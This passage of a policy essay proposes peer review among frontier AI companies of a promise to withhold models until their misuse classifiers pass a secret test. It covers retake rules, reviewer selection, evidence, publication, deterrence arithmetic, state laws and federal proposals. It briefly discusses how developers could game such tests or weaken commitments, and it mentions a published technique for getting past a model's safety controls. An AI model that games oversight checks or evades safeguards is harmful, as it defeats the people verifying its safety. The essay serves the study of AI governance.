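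These checks could still help verify the promise that peer reviewers are least able to examine. If two governments agreed to limit the size of their military training runs, each could look for large undeclared data centres without reading the other's secret plans. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach in the early 1970s. Soviet leaders had long refused to admit inspectors, so the two governments monitored their first arms control agreements with satellites and other methods that did not require entering each other's territory.

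Inspectors would still have to enter a data centre to find out whether someone had tampered with the chips. Belfield suggests letting them examine only a random selection of chips, to protect commercial secrets. Companies might resist even this. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets.

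## A peer review of frontier AI companies, worked through

Under the White House Accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have to hire auditors, but the auditors still have no common promise to check. Suppose the six companies promised not to release a model until it had passed a stated safeguard test, and reviewed one another on whether they kept that promise.

Such a promise is realistic. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). But Anthropic itself chose the standard and judged the result, so a rival deciding whether to wait as well had only Anthropic's word to rely on.

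### Writing the test

Each company could write its own test, or all six could share one. A company knows its own products best, and a test that suits a chatbot may be useless for an agent that writes software. But a company that writes its own test can write one it is sure to pass. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that there are no standards if companies define safety on their own terms.

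A shared test would let outsiders compare the six results, but companies that have to agree on a test may choose one they can all already pass. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, add that AI tests quickly become too easy and that nobody reports the uncertainty in their results. They would rather certify how a company tests and monitors its models than a single score.

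The six companies could follow the same rules but use different test content for each model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders write 1,000 dangerous requests suited to each model and keep them secret, and that each company's classifier must block at least 990. Each company agrees to this pass mark before testing starts and gives the others 60 days' notice of any change.

Retakes need a rule too. A classifier that blocks 98.5% of such requests in the long run is worse than the pass mark requires, but it would still pass by luck about 12% of the time. With five attempts on fresh sets of requests, it would have a 46% chance of passing at least once. Reviewers would therefore need to see every attempt, including the failures.

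The six also have to decide what counts as a release. If only sales to customers count, reviewers can easily date each release, but a company could still use a model for its own research after it failed the test. ARI wants the law to cover internal use because models may become dangerous before anyone outside can buy them. Covering internal use is safer, but reviewers would have to watch the company's own computers all year. The six might start with releases to customers and admit that internal use isn't covered.

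### Choosing the reviewers

Reviewers from rival companies understand the technology and know where a developer under pressure might cut corners. They could also learn trade secrets, and in a group of six they could easily exchange lenient reviews.

Each of the six companies needs two reviewers, which makes 12 assignments a year, but the companies form only 15 pairs. If no two companies review each other in the same year, the assignments use 12 pairs and leave three unused. At least nine pairs must then repeat the next year, possibly with the roles reversed. A company that overlooks a rival's missing test records this year may need that rival to do the same for it next year.

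The 46 countries in the Working Group on Bribery form 1,035 pairs, so every country could have two reviewers every year for 11 years before any pair had to repeat. Governments can still trade favours through alliances, but they can't count on a particular country returning the favour soon.

Outside examiners would avoid this problem, though they depend on the companies for access and perhaps for money. Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements that combine funding with access, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. ARI proposes that each developer eventually choose one licensed examiner and the government assign another. The six could do the same, with an independent chair assigning the second examiner.

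The best arrangement is probably for outsiders to handle the files while safety staff from two rivals suggest questions and challenge the draft findings. The rivals would see no release dates or training methods, which would also reduce the legal risk. The bribery group's consensus rule would let one company friendly to the company under review block a report, so requiring agreement from four of the other five companies would be safer.

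### Collecting the evidence

Examiners could read the company's own test report, inspect the original records or run the test themselves. Reading the report takes little effort and exposes few secrets, but it would rarely catch a company that left out a failed attempt. Inspecting the records shows whether staff ran the test on time, while running the test shows whether the safeguard works. ARI argues that reviewers need both of these checks.

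For this promise, the examiners could keep the secret requests and run the test on the company's premises. They could then compute a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and compare it with the fingerprint of the version on sale. The company could still loosen the classifier after release, so the examiners would also need to send a few test requests later as ordinary customers.

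Examiners who work on the premises and leave the files there would also have less for spies to steal. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets.

### Writing and publishing the report

Customers and journalists would find a simple pass or fail easiest to use, but a company with weak commitments could pass easily. The report should therefore judge separately whether the company kept its commitments and whether those commitments are adequate. Experts can reasonably disagree about adequacy, so the report should include any dissent.

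Reviewers could grade the promise as "kept", "broken", "weakened" or "not verified". "Weakened" would apply if the company lowered its pass mark after proper notice, which is backsliding even if it breaks no rule. "Not verified" should count against the company, because otherwise withholding records would be the easiest way to avoid a bad grade.

Full publication lets other scientists check the work, but it could also teach people how to get past the classifier. A summary is safer, provided the company doesn't decide what to leave out. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's June plan for federal law, Khan (2026) objects to giving companies that choice. Under the plan, a developer would write its safety framework, report on it and choose the redactions. Khan suggests giving a regulator the complete version and letting somebody else settle disputed redactions.

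The six could publish the grade, the score and the number of attempts, but keep the requests secret. The company could add a reply to the report but not veto it.

If the examiners publish their verdict before a model's release, others have time to object, but competitors learn when the model is coming. Publishing months later protects the company's plans but makes the finding almost useless. The examiners could instead give the company their verdict before the release and publish it on release day. If the company failed the review and released the model anyway, the public would learn of the failure that day.

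### Following up

Suppose a company releases a model every three months, an invented but plausible pace. If the reviewers returned after two years, as the bribery group does, the company would have released eight more models, and the one they had criticised would be long out of date. Even an annual visit would come only once every four releases.

This promise applies to each release, so each release needs its own review, although a fixed calendar would be cheaper and let everyone plan. Six companies with four releases each per year would need 24 reviews a year. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed that developers submit models to a new standards body up to 30 days before release, according to Nguyen and colleagues. If each review took 30 days, about two would be under way at any time. The examiners could manage that, but each company would spend a third of the year under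 review.

The companies also need a rule for late reviews. Khan notes that under OpenAI's June plan, a company could release its model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline, so the check would depend on the evaluators having enough staff. Automatically holding the release until the review is finished would protect the public better, but rivals could delay a review to hurt a competitor. The six could allow one short extension, after which the company may release the model with the grade "not verified."

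### What a six-week delay is worth

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

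Suppose a model in the scheme fails its test and the company needs six weeks to fix the classifier. The promise holds if *p* × *C*, the chance of exposure times its cost, is greater than *G*, the gain from a breach. The numbers that follow are invented. Releasing the model on time would earn an extra $50 million a week, so *G* is $300 million. Exposure would cost $500 million in lost customers and staff. A new law might add a fine of 2% of annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $30 billion.

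| Situation | *p* | *C*, $ million | *p* × *C* | *G*, $ million | Promise holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review, no fine | 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 300 | No |
| Review only | 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 300 | No |
| Fine only | 0.1 | 1,100 | 110 | 300 | No |
| Review and fine | 0.5 | 1,100 | 550 | 300 | Yes |
| Review and fine, with a rival about to release | 0.5 | 1,100 | 550 | 600 | No |
| Review only, but it shows that the rival is waiting too | 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 200 | Yes |

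Without a review, the company would keep its promise only if being caught breaking it cost more than $3 billion. A good review lowers that threshold to $600 million, which is still more than the company expects to lose if there is no fine. Even a good review and a fine together are not enough if a rival's launch doubles the gain from breaking the promise.

In the last row, the promise holds without a fine because a company loses less by waiting when its rival waits too. The examiners could bring this about by confirming that the rival had failed its own test and was holding back its model. But giving that confirmation could breach competition law, so the six would need legal advice before relying on it.

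Different guesses would give different answers, and no company knows its *p* or *C* this precisely.

### Who could make a breach expensive

Customers push companies both to be safe and to release models quickly. Fortune (2026) observed in September that two leading companies seemed to be competing to look the most attuned to safety without slowing so much that customers left for a more capable rival. The same customers who might leave after a scandal also want the new model now. Large businesses could be stricter than consumers, because a model that hacks other systems could do them serious damage. They could make passing a review a condition of their contracts.

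Employees may matter more, since they are hard to replace and often know about a breach first. More than 1,100 of them signed a letter in July asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Fortune reports that some in the industry saw the two companies' later training pauses as a direct result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then became much more interested in those practices. He has an obvious interest in this story, but a low published grade could plausibly hurt a company in the same way, by leading recruits to turn it down.

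Investors' reactions are harder to interpret. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced its delay. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, after a sale that raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may think a short delay costs little, which would make *G* smaller than Amodei implies, or they may have been reacting to something else that morning. Even if they were rewarding the delay, they would not necessarily punish a company for breaking a promise.

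Insurers could charge more to a company with a bad grade, as the nuclear operators' insurer does. But Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that the pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million. A single airliner carries $750 million to $2 billion of cover. In cybersecurity, insurers took decades to reduce their clients' risks, and succeeded mainly by insisting on basic precautions such as installing software updates. AI insurers could probably require a developer to run the safeguard test, but they would struggle to judge whether the test was any good.

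Governments are large customers and could refuse to buy a model without a passing grade. Early in 2026 a dispute with the Defense Department over safeguards put Anthropic's $200 million contract at risk, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. But a government can use that much leverage for whatever it wants at the time, including purposes unrelated to the company's promises.

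The US government can also act much more drastically. On 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and because the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff, the company disabled both models for all customers worldwide, The Next Web reports. The government cited a technique, published two days earlier, for getting past one model's safety controls. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor, known weaknesses. So *C* can already be enormous. But a company can't avoid such a penalty by keeping its promises if it doesn't know what triggers the penalty, and ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases without specifying its criteria.

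### Three state laws

A legal backstop is a law or regulator that can act when voluntary review fails. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law for frontier AI.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them, and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. If one of the six wrote the safeguard test into its framework, breaking the promise could become illegal in California.

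New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In the invented example, with a review but no new fine, the expected loss from breaking the promise was $50 million too small to deter the company. A $1 million fine with a 50% chance of exposure would add $500,000 to that expected loss.

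Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This gives reviewers a legal basis that the Accord lacks, but a company that releases a model every three months would release four between audits.

All three laws start from a framework that the company writes. ARI objects that none of them guarantees the framework is adequate, and that developers can revise their commitments at will. Enforcing a company's own wording also gives its lawyers a reason to make that wording vaguer. Peer reviewers could help by publishing a "weakened" grade when this happens, since a state official might have no violation to pursue.

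Congress could also suspend the state laws. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, frontier developers would be audited twice a year, but House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Khan warns that Congress can suspend state laws in a day, while federal evaluators may need years to develop the tests that would replace them.

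### A body like the one for brokers

Several proposals would turn voluntary review into compulsory self-regulation. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms have to join before they can trade securities. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can change them.

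Thomas wants Congress to give the Frontier Model Forum similar powers over AI developers, under a new federal agency. If a company released a model without completing the required tests, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. The rules might keep up with the technology because small changes to the tests could take effect at once, though the agency could reverse them. Rivals could also agree on safety rules without breaking competition law, because a statute would authorise their cooperation.

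The proposal would fix the main weakness in the worked example by supplying *C*, but the number of pairs would still be small. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while Mark Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen, each with great political influence. He would add independent directors and strong protection for whistleblowers, and he argues that a federal agency could watch a dozen companies closely. In a version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he acknowledges that many governance details are still unspecified.

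Hassabis also took FINRA as his model. Under his plan, developers would submit their models voluntarily at first, but later they would have to do so before deploying them in the United States. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Bloomberg reported three days after he published the plan in July that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. They think the form is reasonable but worry about the funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose securities they rated, and their good ratings turned out to be unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues would keep all industry money away from the people who decide what "safe" means, and let companies pay only for shared testing tools.

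### Amodei's plan

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei no longer thinks voluntary promises are enough, although his company has made more of them than most. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," because a single defector could put the public at risk (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

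His plan has five parts. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a model's release or even its training. Every frontier company would give evaluators roughly the access an employee has, an idea that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares to bank supervision. Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. They also could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

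The plan would turn the promise in the worked example into a legal duty and close its gap on internal use. The waiting period would also give examiners time to work. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, according to Nolan, which is at least twice as long as the review in the example. Anthropic itself is trying only 14 days, and Parekh reports that Amodei calls the company's steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Calling them experiments is at least honest after Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause, but it gives rivals little to rely on.

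The five parts do not include penalties, but Anthropic's June proposals included fines tied to a company's global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have followed the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate."

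The proposals differ most in who could actually stop a release.

| Proposal | Who would test the model | Who could stop its release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | A federal testing centre | Not the testing centre |
| Thomas | The developer, using tests that the Frontier Model Forum requires | The Forum, or the agency above it by going to court |
| Hassabis | A new standards body | The body, once its review became compulsory |
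| ARI | Government examiners | The government in an emergency, but only for 72 hours unless it asks a court for longer |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Government agencies or organisations they license | The government, through a defined procedure |

None of this is law. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, have called AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

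### With a law, would anyone need the peers?

A legal backstop could supply most of what the voluntary scheme lacks. It could make reluctant companies take part, give examiners a right to stay after a harsh finding, and attach a serious penalty to a bad grade. The nuclear operators' reviews drew much of their force from the regulator behind them. On this view, the law doesn't have to punish often, because a company that knows a regulator will see a "broken" grade has a reason to fix its classifier first.

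The opposing argument is that a government that can test models, inspect company files and block releases doesn't need competitors to review each other. Such reviews would add delay, create another route for leaks and tempt companies to trade favours. Khan observes that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. Companies could also cite peer review as a reason for Congress not to act.

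This second argument is strong, but it assumes a regulator that doesn't yet exist. The methods for measuring the worst risks are unfinished, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the people who could develop them increasingly work for the companies. The lawmakers behind the three state laws don't seem to think those laws are enough. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, they called on the leading developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

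For the next few years, a review by the six companies would probably add more than it duplicated, provided its findings went to an official who could act on them. If government examiners became good at grading the companies, the companies could stop grading one another, which is the part of the review where favours and leaks are most likely. Regulators would still want rivals' engineers to look for ways to cheat the test, because those engineers know best how a developer might pass it with a classifier that doesn't work.
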